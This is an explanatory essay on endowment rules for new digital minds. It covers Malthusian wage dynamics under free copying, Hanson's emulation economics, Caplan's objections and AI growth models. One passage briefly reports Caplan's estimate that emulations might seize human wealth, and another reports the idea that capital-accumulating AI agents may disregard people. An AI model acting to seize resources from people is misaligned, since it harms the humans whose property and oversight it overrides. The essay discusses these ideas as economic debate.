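# Endowment rules for new digital minds and the risk of subsistence incomes

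## What are endowment rules, and what is a Malthusian equilibrium?

An endowment rule states what a creator must provide for a new mind before bringing it into existence. Philosophers and economists have discussed such rules mainly for digital minds, which run on computer hardware. Software can be copied in moments, so a population of digital minds could grow far faster than any human population has. The discussion stems from an old worry in economics that when output rises, a population free to grow will do so until income per head falls back to where it started.

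In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. At least some people would create enormous numbers of children without the means to support them, and any social welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would likely respond by restricting the rate of reproduction, perhaps by requiring prospective parents to post a bond before creating a child or by issuing reproductive permits by quota. They argue that if such limits would be acceptable for humans with this ability, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds that really have it.

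A quota caps the number of newcomers but doesn't regulate how well each of them lives. A bond is a kind of endowment rule, because it puts a price on every birth instead of capping the number. How much it achieves depends on its size, and Shulman and Bostrom say only that it should be "adequate to meet the needs of offspring", which could mean electricity and a server or a good deal more.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give a further reason for regulation in a later list of proposals, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Most human children have parents who care what becomes of them, but the creator of a digital mind may be a profit-seeking firm or a state, which may lack parental sympathy.

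### Digital minds and their running cost

Nobody has shown that a digital mind exists. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines one as a computer system capable of subjective experience and reports a survey of 67 researchers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% probability that someone will have created one by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already took the idea seriously. The argument about endowments doesn't depend on these forecasts, because it concerns what would follow if digital minds existed and their interests mattered morally.

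Much of the economic writing concerns emulations (also called uploads or ems), which are digital minds made by copying the structure of a particular human brain. The technology is a long way off. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no method had yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism, and Caviola and Saad's respondents expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning instead. Economists like emulations because an emulation would have the skills and motives of the person it copies, which makes it easy to reason about. Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First* that a copy needs no childhood or training. It can start work at once, and the population can grow as fast as factories make hardware and someone pays for it.

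A digital mind's running cost is what it takes each year to pay for its hardware, energy, cooling and space. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to fall well below the cost of supporting a human body. Running cost also depends on how fast the mind thinks, so any figure for it assumes a particular speed. A mind that thinks twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology.

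### Three endowment rules

Hanson describes a new copy's income as its wages plus the interest on any wealth it starts with. If *w* is the yearly wage, *E* the endowment and *r* the rate of return, the copy's income is *w* + *rE*. Comparing these terms with the running cost, *c*, makes it easy to distinguish three possible rules.

- The **bare-running-cost rule** asks only that *w* + *rE* be at least *c*. If the expected wage covers running cost, the creator need not hand over anything.
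- The **sufficiency rule** asks for a fixed endowment, large enough to support a good life and so to yield more than running cost.
- The **equal-share rule** asks for an endowment equal to the average holding of the existing population.

A hypothetical example shows how much the rules differ. Running a mind costs 10 units a year, and property returns 5%. The fixed sum under the sufficiency rule is 400, and existing minds own 1,000 each on average. A creator wants to make one more mind, which has a job waiting at a wage of 12.

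| Rule | Creator hands over | Yearly income at a wage of 12 | Yearly income if the wage later falls to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare running cost | 0 | 12 | 4 (running cost is 10) |
| Sufficiency | 400 | 32 | 24 |
| Equal share | 1,000 | 62 | 54 |

Under the bare-running-cost rule, the creator could start the new mind 40 units in debt, since interest of 2 a year would still leave it the 10 it needs to keep running. Hanson anticipates this and calls it a negative endowment, a loan to the copy for the price of its own brain and body. The last column shows a weakness in the rule, which checks the new mind's means only once, on the day of creation. A stricter version could make the creator set aside 200, enough to pay the running cost indefinitely out of interest. The new mind would then be safe from deletion for lack of money, but if it earned no wage it would have nothing to spend on anything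 else.

All three rules require the creator to pay the endowment from their own resources. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17* reports Nick Bostrom's argument, from his book *Superintelligence*, that a population whose new members draw on a common pool will probably grow until resources run short, and that making parents pay avoids this.

### The Malthusian model

The claim that population growth eats up prosperity goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the production side of the model in one line:

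*Y* = *A* · *F*(*T*, *L*)

Output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A*, the quantity of land *T* and the quantity of labour *L*. Land is the fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot grow with the population. For digital minds the fixed factor might be sites for generating energy. (Korinek himself expects an economy of advanced machines to have no such bottleneck, a point on which a good deal turns.)

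With land fixed, each extra worker adds less output than the one before. In a farming example from *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, part of CORE Econ's online economics textbook, 800 farmers grow 504,000 kg of grain on a given area, or 630 kg each. With 1,600 farmers on the same land, the harvest rises to 778,000 kg, which is only 486 kg each.

The other half of the model describes births and deaths. In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the economic historian Gregory Clark reduces it to three assumptions: the birth rate rises with living standards, the death rate falls as they rise, and living standards fall as population grows. The first two imply that births equal deaths at some level of income, and the third pushes the economy towards that level. When income is above it, births exceed deaths, so the population grows and income per head falls. When income is below it,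 the population shrinks, and income per head rises because each survivor has more land. Population and income stop changing only when births equal deaths, and this state is the Malthusian equilibrium.

In CORE Econ's example, the balance lies at 500 kg of grain per farmer, with 1,500 farmers on the land. A better plough raises output to 600 kg each. The farmers are now a fifth richer, so their population grows until there are 2,100 of them and each is back at 500 kg. The total harvest has risen from 750,000 kg to 1,050,000 kg, but this 40% increase has all gone to supporting a population that is also 40% larger.

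A little algebra shows that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Most empirical work on the subject uses equations like those in *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany between 1730 and 1870. Leaving out random shocks, they are:

- *w* = *α* − *βp* (the wage rises with technology *α* and falls with population *p*)
- *b* = *c*₁ + *γw* (births rise with the wage)
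- *d* = *c*₂ − *δw* (deaths fall with the wage)

Here *w* and *p* are logarithms, and *β*, *γ* and *δ* measure how strongly one variable responds to another. Setting births equal to deaths gives an equilibrium wage of (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/(*γ* + *δ*). Technology, *α*, affects only the equilibrium population, which is (*α* − *w*)/*β*.

Economists usually call the resting level "subsistence income", and Clark concedes that the phrase leads people to picture a population on the edge of starvation. The model implies nothing of the kind. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so by definition incomes were at their resting level both times. Yet an unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine in 1650, when two pounds would have kept him alive and fit for work. (How well the model describes human history in general is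 a separate dispute.)

Birth and death rates determine the resting level of income. It is higher when people have fewer children or die at higher rates at any given income. *The Determinants of Subsistence Income in a Malthusian World* (Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf, 2010) models another influence, progress in manufacturing, which makes food more expensive relative to other goods. In the model, since children need food, parents respond by having fewer of them and buying more manufactured goods, and the population stabilises at a higher income. Progress in farming has no such effect.

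A digital mind has a subsistence income if its income only just covers its running cost. The resting income is the level at which the population stops growing. The two are equal if creators keep making new minds as long as income exceeds running cost, which is roughly what the forecast of universal poverty assumes under free entry (anyone may create another worker whenever it is profitable). An endowment rule requires a payment at creation. This makes each birth more expensive for the creator and is meant to stop births while incomes are still above running cost. In Clark's model, a limit on births does raise income. It is harder to say whether a required payment works as a limit, since the creator may expect to get the money back.

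### Wage, income and wealth

The phrase "falling to subsistence" can refer to a population's wages, income, or wealth. A mind's wage is what it earns by working. Its income is that wage plus what its property yields, and its wealth is the value of that property.

CORE Econ's farm can illustrate the difference. Going from 1,400 farmers to 1,600 raises the harvest from 723,000 kg to 778,000 kg, so each additional farmer in that range adds about 275 kg. In a competitive labour market that is also the wage, because no employer would pay a worker more than the worker adds. Income per head at 1,500 farmers is 500 kg, and the other 225 kg is rent, which goes to whoever owns the land. At a 5% return, land that yields 225 kg a year is worth 4,500 kg, so that is the wealth per head. Income per head is 500 kg whoever owns the land. Each farmer lives on that amount if they all own equal plots, but most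 people live on 275 kg if a few families own all the land.

*The economics of early inequality* describes a region in Malthusian equilibrium, where average food income has settled at the resting level but some households are richer than others. The rich have more surviving children than they need to replace themselves and the poor have fewer, so some children of the elite drop into the class below in every generation.

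Wages and wealth can move in opposite directions. Hanson's 1994 essay predicts that copying would lower wages and raise total wealth, though wealth per copy might fall because copies multiply faster than wealth does. His later paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models machines that live off wages and biological humans who live off property. It finds that consumption per machine intelligence falls rapidly, while consumption per human can rise rapidly as long as humans keep a fixed fraction of all capital.

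None of the three endowment rules protects the wage. The bare-running-cost rule protects income, but only up to the running cost and only at the moment of creation, and it lets a mind start with no property. The sufficiency rule protects a fixed amount of wealth. In the invented case above, that wealth is 400 units, which yields 20 units a year whatever happens to wages, as long as the mind keeps the 400 and the return stays at 5%. The equal-share rule protects wealth relative to everyone else's, because a newcomer starts with the average holding, whatever that is. If average holdings fell from 1,000 to 50, a creator who gave a new mind 50 would fully comply, and the mind would draw 2.5 units a year from its property against a running cost of 10.

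## Why would free copying push wages down to running cost?

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having a copy of herself. Someone offers to pay for one. The original would keep her job and her spouse, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes she would agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its income would reach some minimum. She keeps agreeing as long as contract lawyers earn more than that minimum. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers what they can charge, so the copying stops only when their wage has fallen to her minimum.

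The argument that free copying would push wages down to running cost assumes that copies arrive fully trained, so a high wage attracts competitors at once, and that only factories and funds limit their number. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson contrasts this with today's economy, which can make machines quickly but not people. A worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than one with 500, so the shortage of people limits output.

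The third premise is that a few minds willing to work for low pay are enough to lower wages across a trade. If one capable lawyer accepts 10 units a year and all the others insist on 50, copies of that lawyer can fill every post. Many of the old lawyers would then lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers had risen, and a large share of the profession would be copies of a single person. The wage in each trade eventually falls to the lowest that any capable copy will accept. Hanson extends this to trades in which no emulation has yet trained, since it would be profitable to make copies who intend to learn the work, provided someone lends the money.

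Hanson thinks several things would slow the fall in wages, though he doesn't think they would prevent it. A profession full of one person's copies might do badly at work that needs originality. Emulations without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. Newcomers would also need time to learn a job from the people already doing it.

He also assumed that emulation would come before human-level artificial intelligence, which now looks like the wrong order. His wage argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because in the 2012 talk he first derives falling wages for any machine that factories can make and that can replace people at most jobs. He adds what is specific to emulations only afterwards.

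### How low is the floor?

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for where the wage in each type of job would settle. In symbols it is:

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *m*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training the first worker, *n* is the number of trained copies, and *m* is the extra payoff needed for two productive emulations to compete for the job.

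Training cost raises wages much more when a trade employs few copies. Suppose *h* is 10 a year, *m* is 0.5, and paying off the training cost takes 50,000 a year. If the trade employs 100,000 copies, each has to contribute only 0.5 towards training, and the wage is 11. If it employs 100, each has to contribute 500, and the wage is 510.5. So the forecast of wages near running cost applies to trades that employ many copies. A specialist in a small trade would earn far more, but nearly all of it would go to whoever paid for the training.

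Talent would also lose most of its wage premium. Hanson observes that the ablest mind costs no more to copy than any other, in a passage from his book that Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason, quotes on the economics website Econlib. Employers today hire fewer lawyers than janitors partly because lawyers are expensive. If lawyers cost no more than janitors, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

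Hanson's estimates of the final wage vary widely. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book on a society of emulations, predicts that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities. He expects this by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. If running a mind cost 10, a wage of 40 would fit this forecast and leave the mind 30 to spend. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016) raised the question of whether wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, and an unsigned reply, evidently from Hanson, gave 10% as a guess at the typical figure. The argument supports a fall in wages much more strongly than it supports any particular final level.

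### A worked example

Consider an invented economy of *N* equally able digital minds, in which the yearly wage is:

*w* = 100 × √(1000/*N*)

The wage falls as the number of minds, *N*, rises because the minds share a fixed factor, such as sites for generating energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a related argument in which the bottleneck is factories and roads. Running a mind costs 10 a year.

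With 1,000 minds the wage is 100, so a creator who makes one more gets a worker that brings in 100 and costs 10 to run. Under free entry, creators will keep making minds until the wage falls to 10. Solving 100 × √(1000/*N*) = 10 gives *N* = 100,000 minds.

| Number of minds | Yearly wage | Total wages | Rent on the fixed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 25,000 | 20 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
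| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 400,000 | 5 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The rent column assumes that each mind's wage equals what the last mind added contributes to output. Under that assumption, with this wage curve, the owners of the energy sites always collect as much as all the workers combined.

As the population grows from 1,000 minds to 100,000, total wages and total rent both rise tenfold, but the amount workers have left each year after paying for their hardware falls from 90,000 to zero. If the original 1,000 minds own the energy sites in equal shares, each one's income rises from 200 to 1,010 despite the lower wage. An original mind with no share has only its wage, so its income falls from 100 to 10. For this reason, Hanson advised people in 1994 to hold mutual funds and real estate, and to look for ways to sell a fraction of their future wages in exchange for other assets.

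Suppose running cost halves to 5. At first each mind earns 5 more than it needs, but that surplus is a reason to create more minds, until there are 400,000 earning 5 each. If better technology instead raised the 100 in the wage formula to 200 while running cost stayed at 10, the population would again reach 400,000 and the wage would return to 10. This result depends on the energy sites staying fixed while the population grows, an assumption that the growth models address.

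### Investors in place of parents

Hanson says human parents decide whether to have children based on things like how much they value children, what children cost, what children might pay back later, and the standard of living in a larger family. He admits that we can't tell from theory alone whether a population with these motives grows faster than its wealth. For the past few centuries, human wealth has grown faster than population.

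An investor who pays for a copy of the contract lawyer doesn't need any of those motives. The investor compares the copy's wage with its running cost and goes ahead if the difference will repay the outlay. (The copy might even begin life owing the money, a possibility that matters for the bare-running-cost rule.)

This changes what stops population growth. Among farmers, poverty stops it, because poor parents raise fewer surviving children. When outside capital pays for each newcomer, the population will keep growing even if existing minds have nothing to spare, as long as the next mind can earn enough to cover its costs. Growth stops when creators find that another mind would lose money, and nobody has to starve for that to happen. A copy whose trade went badly could still run out of funds and lose its hardware, which Hanson calls being "evicted" from its brain and body.

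Digital minds' incomes would also probably settle closer to bare upkeep than people's did. A human population can stop growing while its members still earn well above what they need to stay alive, as England's did around 1400. But if digital minds earned more than their running cost, others could profit by making more copies, and under free entry they would do so until the gap closed.

Wages could fall even lower if minds felt something like parental affection for their copies. A mind that enjoyed the company of its copies might make them at a loss, which would raise the population in the example above 100,000. Hanson expects such lineages to become numerous for a while and then dwindle, because they'd be spending wealth that more careful lineages were using to grow.

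### Would most minds refuse?

Hanson grants that few of the people who would make productive emulations would work at subsistence level today. If their values stayed typical, the population explosion would end at what he calls a values limit, where almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. In the worked example, if every mind refused to be copied at a wage below 25, entry would stop at 16,000 minds. A subsistence limit comes later, when a further cut in the standard of living would damage a mind's work so badly that it couldn't earn even the reduced standard.

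A limit based on values keeps wages up only if nearly everyone capable shares it. Suppose 999 of the original 1,000 minds refuse to make copies that would work for less than 25, but the other one accepts 10. Its copies keep multiplying after the rest have stopped, so the wage falls below 25 toward 10. The refusal of the 999 changes who does the work but doesn't raise the wage.

Hanson argues that refusers would also become rare over time. As wages fell, new copies would come only from those still willing to be copied, and copying passes on a mind's values far more reliably than raising a child does. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay a loan. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagines "open source" emulations who let anyone copy them, with a few restrictions, and do almost any job for the price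 of their hardware. Everyone else could then charge more than that only if they did the job better.

Hanson's long-run argument relies on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), which models natural selection acting on what people want. In its equilibrium, every agent has the preferences that maximise biological fitness given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. Hanson infers that if values are heritable, small families in rich countries are a temporary aberration. Selection in humans has been too slow to keep up with economic change. A generation of copies lasts only until the next copying, so selection could catch up.

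The model supports a forecast of misery less than the phrase "maximum population" suggests. Its selected agents behave as if they were maximising the undiscounted sum of well-being per head across present and future generations, so they work and save a good deal. Collins explains in *Natural selection and saving* that harsh environments in the model favour a preference for saving and lead to sparse populations with a lot of capital per head. Hanson is similarly moderate. He expects selection to favour the lineages that earn the best long-term return, and he says they would give up "frills" that don't help them produce but would not become as poor as possible.

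People disagree about how much counts as a frill. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander predicted that drugs and mental tweaks would leave emulations thinking only about the task at hand. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks raise output however motivated a worker is, that a wandering mind helps find hidden problems, and that people who focus only on their immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships with colleagues. That seems right about human work today, but it's less reassuring about minds that creators have had a long time to modify, and Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

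A mind that demands a high income can also survive if it is productive enough. Hanson specifies in a footnote that competition drives down wages per unit of work. If one mind does one unit of work a year for 10, and another demands 16 a year but does two units, the second is cheaper, at 8 per unit. It keeps its higher income until someone finds an equally productive mind that accepts less.

So the selection argument persuasively counters the idea that individual reluctance would hold wages up, though it assumes that creators may copy whomever they like. Creators could get around individual reluctance by finding a more willing mind, but that would not get them around a rule that bound them all.

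### Could families of copies hold wages up?

Hanson writes that "even a few such uploads" would bring wages down, but he specifies in a footnote that he means enough uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high. The book passage that Caplan quotes includes the same condition, that the emulations have not organised to avoid competing with each other. But Hanson expects the copies of one person, whom he calls a clan, to trust one another more than families do and to negotiate over labour as a unit, which sounds like a promising basis for a cartel.

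If a single clan or cartel controlled all copying in the worked example and wanted the largest total surplus over running costs, it would stop at 25,000 copies and a wage of 20. Any further copy would reduce the other copies' wages by more in total than it earned after expenses. If there were instead *k* equal clans, each choosing its own number of copies while taking the others' numbers as given, the wage would be 10/(1 − 1/(2*k*)). That is 13.3 with two clans, 10.5 with ten, and 10.005 with a thousand. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, though a single trade might have only a handful. The formula also assumes that nobody outside the clans can do the work. One outsider of equal ability, willing to accept 10 and free to make copies, would bring the wage back to 10.

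Hanson estimates that the slack is small. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers a case where the best clan could take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day and the second-best could take none. If the two coordinated completely on wages and competed only with the third-best, they could take 30 and 10 minutes. He thinks the best workers could plausibly gain two to six minutes per hour of work, on top of the breaks they need to be productive. That is 3% to 10% of their time, roughly in line with the guess that wages would be 10% above subsistence.

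A commenter in the Overcoming Bias discussion doubted that even this much would last. A copy who must choose between deletion and a wage below the clan's minimum will take the wage, and its own copies will then undercut everybody else. The reply, again evidently Hanson's, was that members would be under contract. The clan pays for training and marketing and takes a fraction of each member's wages, so a member can't agree to work for a bare subsistence wage. Clans that failed to enforce such contracts would go bankrupt.

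This explains well how a clan recovers its fixed costs, the *T*/*n* in the wage formula. The contract keeps the wage above running cost, but the worker gains little because the difference belongs to the clan. Another participant in the thread pointed out that the clan might not spend it on its members' leisure. Contracts also don't prevent theft. Hanson worried in 1994 that an emulation who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit copies working as slaves in hidden places, where the clan could hardly enforce its minimum wage.

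### Caplan's objections

Caplan has criticised Hanson's forecast at length, but he accepts the part about wages. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but thinks it will apply once minds can be copied like software. In *What the Future Holds*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he sums up the view he and Hanson share as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (The economist Julian Simon argued that growing human populations tend to become richer.) Humans would live well because they own land, capital and the robots, while the robots would have only their wages. Caplan finds this prospect cheerful because he doesn't believe that emulations would be conscious.

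Caplan disagrees about who the workers would be and the terms they would work under. In a list of ten objections on Econlib, he asks why creators wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Caplan (2016) later argued that most emulations would effectively be slaves, because most people wouldn't regard them as human, so the law wouldn't either, and creators would be free to follow their own interests. Moral and legal barriers aside, he thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is not knowing what they can do, since an owner who sets quotas blindly ends up punishing people who were already doing their best. Copying would solve this problem, because an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, see what they achieve, and hold every later copy to that standard.

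In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour. He models emulations on the few hundred most productive people alive, and torture would not get the best work from such people. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he challenged Caplan to name real workers who were both robot-like and outstandingly productive. He also argues in *The Age of Em* that slavery would bring little profit, because an owner gains only the difference between a worker's wage and its upkeep, and competition would already have removed most of that difference.

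Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that the research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built the bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. This is only one case, and Caplan admits that Soviet and Nazi slave labour was normally unproductive, though he blames that on camps whose main purpose was to crush enemies. His claim about information also has a weakness. Peter McCluskey, commenting under the slavery post, calculated that a human owner who checked on typical emulations once a day would see them once every three or four years of the emulations' time, which is about as closely as shipowners could supervise the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago.

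If Caplan is right about slavery, the forecast of subsistence becomes easier to defend. Hanson's argument depends on at least a few capable minds accepting a wage near running cost. An owner who can compel work doesn't need their consent, so the minds' values couldn't keep their incomes above that level. For the first generation, Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment afterwards or die against their will.

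Caplan also doubts that humans would keep the property that is supposed to make them rich. Emulations could live through millennia in one human year, and he estimates that even a 0.5% chance per generation of seizing human wealth would add up to about 40% over that year. Hanson replied that he had offered humans a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee. The workers' wage might be the same whoever owns the energy sites, since free entry drives it towards running cost.

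Hanson and Caplan disagree most about growth. Hanson's working assumption is that an emulation economy would double every month. Caplan would be amazed if it even doubled the world's present annual growth rate, because zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would get in the way. Hanson answers that people could have said the same before farming and before industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replies that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles.

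Even if Caplan is right about the bottlenecks, they wouldn't necessarily help the workers. Suppose factories in the worked example can supply hardware for only 25,000 minds, so the wage stays at 20. To profit from that wage, creators would bid against one another for the machines until running a mind also cost 20. The minds would again have nothing left over, and the extra 10 a year would go to the hardware's owners.

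## Do economic growth models support the forecast?

In the worked example, wages fell because the supply of energy sites stayed fixed while the number of minds grew. Economists have built several models of an economy in which machines can do every job. Some predict falling human wages and others rising ones, largely because the models differ in which inputs can grow. Their predictions vary less for a digital mind that has to pay for its own hardware, because its wage and its running cost tend to move together.

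### Hanson's model of machine workers

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson adds computers to a textbook growth model:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵅ · *K*ᵝ · *M*ᵞ

Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M*, and all other capital *K*, which includes factories and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson sets them at 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. Since they add up to 0.77, doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson doesn't name a fixed factor, but the effect is the same as if some further input, such as land, had not doubled.

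Labour is the sum of human and machine workers. One unit of machine labour replaces exactly one unit of human labour, so the two are perfect substitutes.

The fall in wages comes from what investors do with computers. They can use a computer as an ordinary machine or run a worker on it, and they switch to whichever pays better until both pay the same. A worker's wage, *w*, therefore equals what a computer has to earn in a year to be worth buying:

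*w* = (*r* + *d*) × *P*

Here *P* is the price of the computer, *r* is the interest rate, and *d* is the rate at which computer prices fall. An owner has to recover the interest on the purchase and the value the computer loses as newer ones get cheaper. If prices halve every two years, *d* is about 0.35. If investors want a return of 50% a year, which is plausible in an economy growing as fast as the one Hanson describes, a computer that costs 100 must earn about 85 a year. Two years later the same computer costs 50 and has to earn about 42, so the wage has halved too. Humans doing the same jobs can't charge more than the machines.

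None of this happens while computers are too expensive to replace people. In that phase, wages rise with output per person, so the model is consistent with the long rise in wages since industrialisation.

Hanson assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. The economy's growth rate is then:

- before machine workers: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year
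- with machine workers: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year

The jump comes from labour's exponent of 0.25. At first it applies to a human population growing at 1.5% a year. Once machines can do the work, labour's exponent is added to the exponent for computers, whose price is falling by 34.7% a year (a continuously compounded rate, like the 45%). Output then doubles every 18 months, and the number of workers grows faster still. Over ten years at these rates, output rises about 90-fold and the workforce about 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls to 1/32 of its starting level.

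The size of the jump depends heavily on how fast hardware prices fall. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on a later growth model, report that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. If prices fall by 8% a year instead of halving every two years (29% a year), Hanson's equation gives growth of about 14% a year, and the wage takes about eight years to halve.

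Better software could make up for slower chips, though. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, since revised), Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. They also calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years, about as fast as the workforce grows in Hanson's model.

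Hanson's model is less useful for predicting dates. In 2001 he cited his earlier projection that the world economy would begin doubling every year or two around 2025, which hasn't happened. Small changes in the assumptions also change the timing a great deal. In a version where technology improves with production experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the economy's doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

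### Human income from capital

In this model, a human whose wage fell to 1/32 of its old level could still become much richer. Suppose humans keep a constant fraction of all capital, including a claim on the machine workers' earnings. They could have that claim because they own the machines or because the machines owe them money. Human income is then a constant fraction of output and grows by 45% a year. The human population grows by 1.5% a year, so income per person rises almost 80-fold in a decade.

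Even if humans' share of output halved every two years, their income per person would still grow by about 9% a year. But people have to reinvest to keep a constant share, because someone who spent all their investment returns would own the same amount of capital after ten years, in an economy 90 times larger.

An average can also be high when some people own nothing. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to bring ever-rising inequality, with most wealth going to the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated investors. They argue that the need for workers has so far limited this process, since "hammers grow less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use all of them". Investors who can also build workers don't face that limit.

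*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply from January 2026, notes that, by most estimates, firms don't replace labour with capital very easily. These estimates are good evidence about present economies but provide little evidence about machines that could do every job. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that the most determined savers might not be human. Competition would probably favour firms and AI agents that keep accumulating capital, and they may have no interest in buying anything from people. If so, a constant human share of capital would be hard to maintain.

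### Restrepo's model of abundant compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less gloomy conclusion about human wages. He assumes that a finite amount of computing resources, or compute, can replicate every kind of human work, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. His model also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both compute and the number of people doubles output, and it includes nothing equivalent to land.

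He separates bottleneck work, which must keep expanding or growth eventually stalls, from supplementary work, which need not expand. Energy production and science may be bottleneck work, and hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Compute ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

From then on, a person's work is worth exactly as much as the compute that could replace them. If replicating an accountant takes 1,000 units of compute and each unit produces goods worth 50 a year, the accountant earns 50,000 a year. People in supplementary jobs earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, so nobody automates those jobs.

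Labour's share of income goes to zero because total wages level off while output grows with compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all computers together might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10²⁵ of total compute.

Total wages are nevertheless at least as high as they were before automation. Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. The rest of the economy loses their current contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If those wages were lower than the old ones, the move would raise total output. That can't happen, because production in a competitive economy is already arranged so that no such gain is available.

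The argument has two weak points. First, it starts from an economy with no automation, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would also gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation. They point to evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Second, the argument assumes that only labour and compute are scarce. Restrepo accepts that it fails if other finite resources matter, because people in the AI-free zone would have to compete for them with the automated economy. Even then, he says, the sum of wages and returns to land would rise, which helps people who own land.

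Restrepo and Hanson disagree about what happens to the value of compute as it becomes plentiful. In Hanson's model, each computer earns less as the number of computers grows, and wages fall with those earnings. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level.

Recent evidence is mixed on whether compute will keep its value. In the 2026 interview, Trammell described Moore's law as a sign that the value of computation halves every 18 months, because people run out of uses for it that fast. But Patel said that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips and far more compute had become available. He attributed this to smarter models, which make each chip more useful. Three years of high demand can't show that compute will keep its value, but they are evidence against assuming that its value must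 fall.

### Why a digital mind may have nothing left over

Suppose a human accountant in Restrepo's economy earns 50,000 and needs 10,000 for food and housing. A digital accountant has to rent the 1,000 units of compute it runs on. The table uses these invented numbers to show what happens if each unit of compute doubles in value.

| | Compute at 50 a unit | Compute at 100 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wage for the job | 50,000 | 100,000 |
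| Human's living costs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Left for the human | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| Digital mind's compute bill | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Left for the digital mind | 0 | 0 |

The wage could buy a lot of goods, but the digital mind has to spend all of it on compute. If it kept 5,000 for itself, it would fall behind on its compute bill, and the hardware's owner could rent the hardware to someone who would pay in full.

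An extension of Restrepo's model shows why growth wouldn't help digital minds that rent their compute. When compute also does scientific research, technology keeps improving, and his equations imply that human wages rise with it. If compute grew by 40% a year, technology and wages might both grow by 20%. But the value of a unit of compute would rise at the same rate, so a digital mind's rent would rise as fast as its wages, while human workers would gain because their brains don't run on rented compute.

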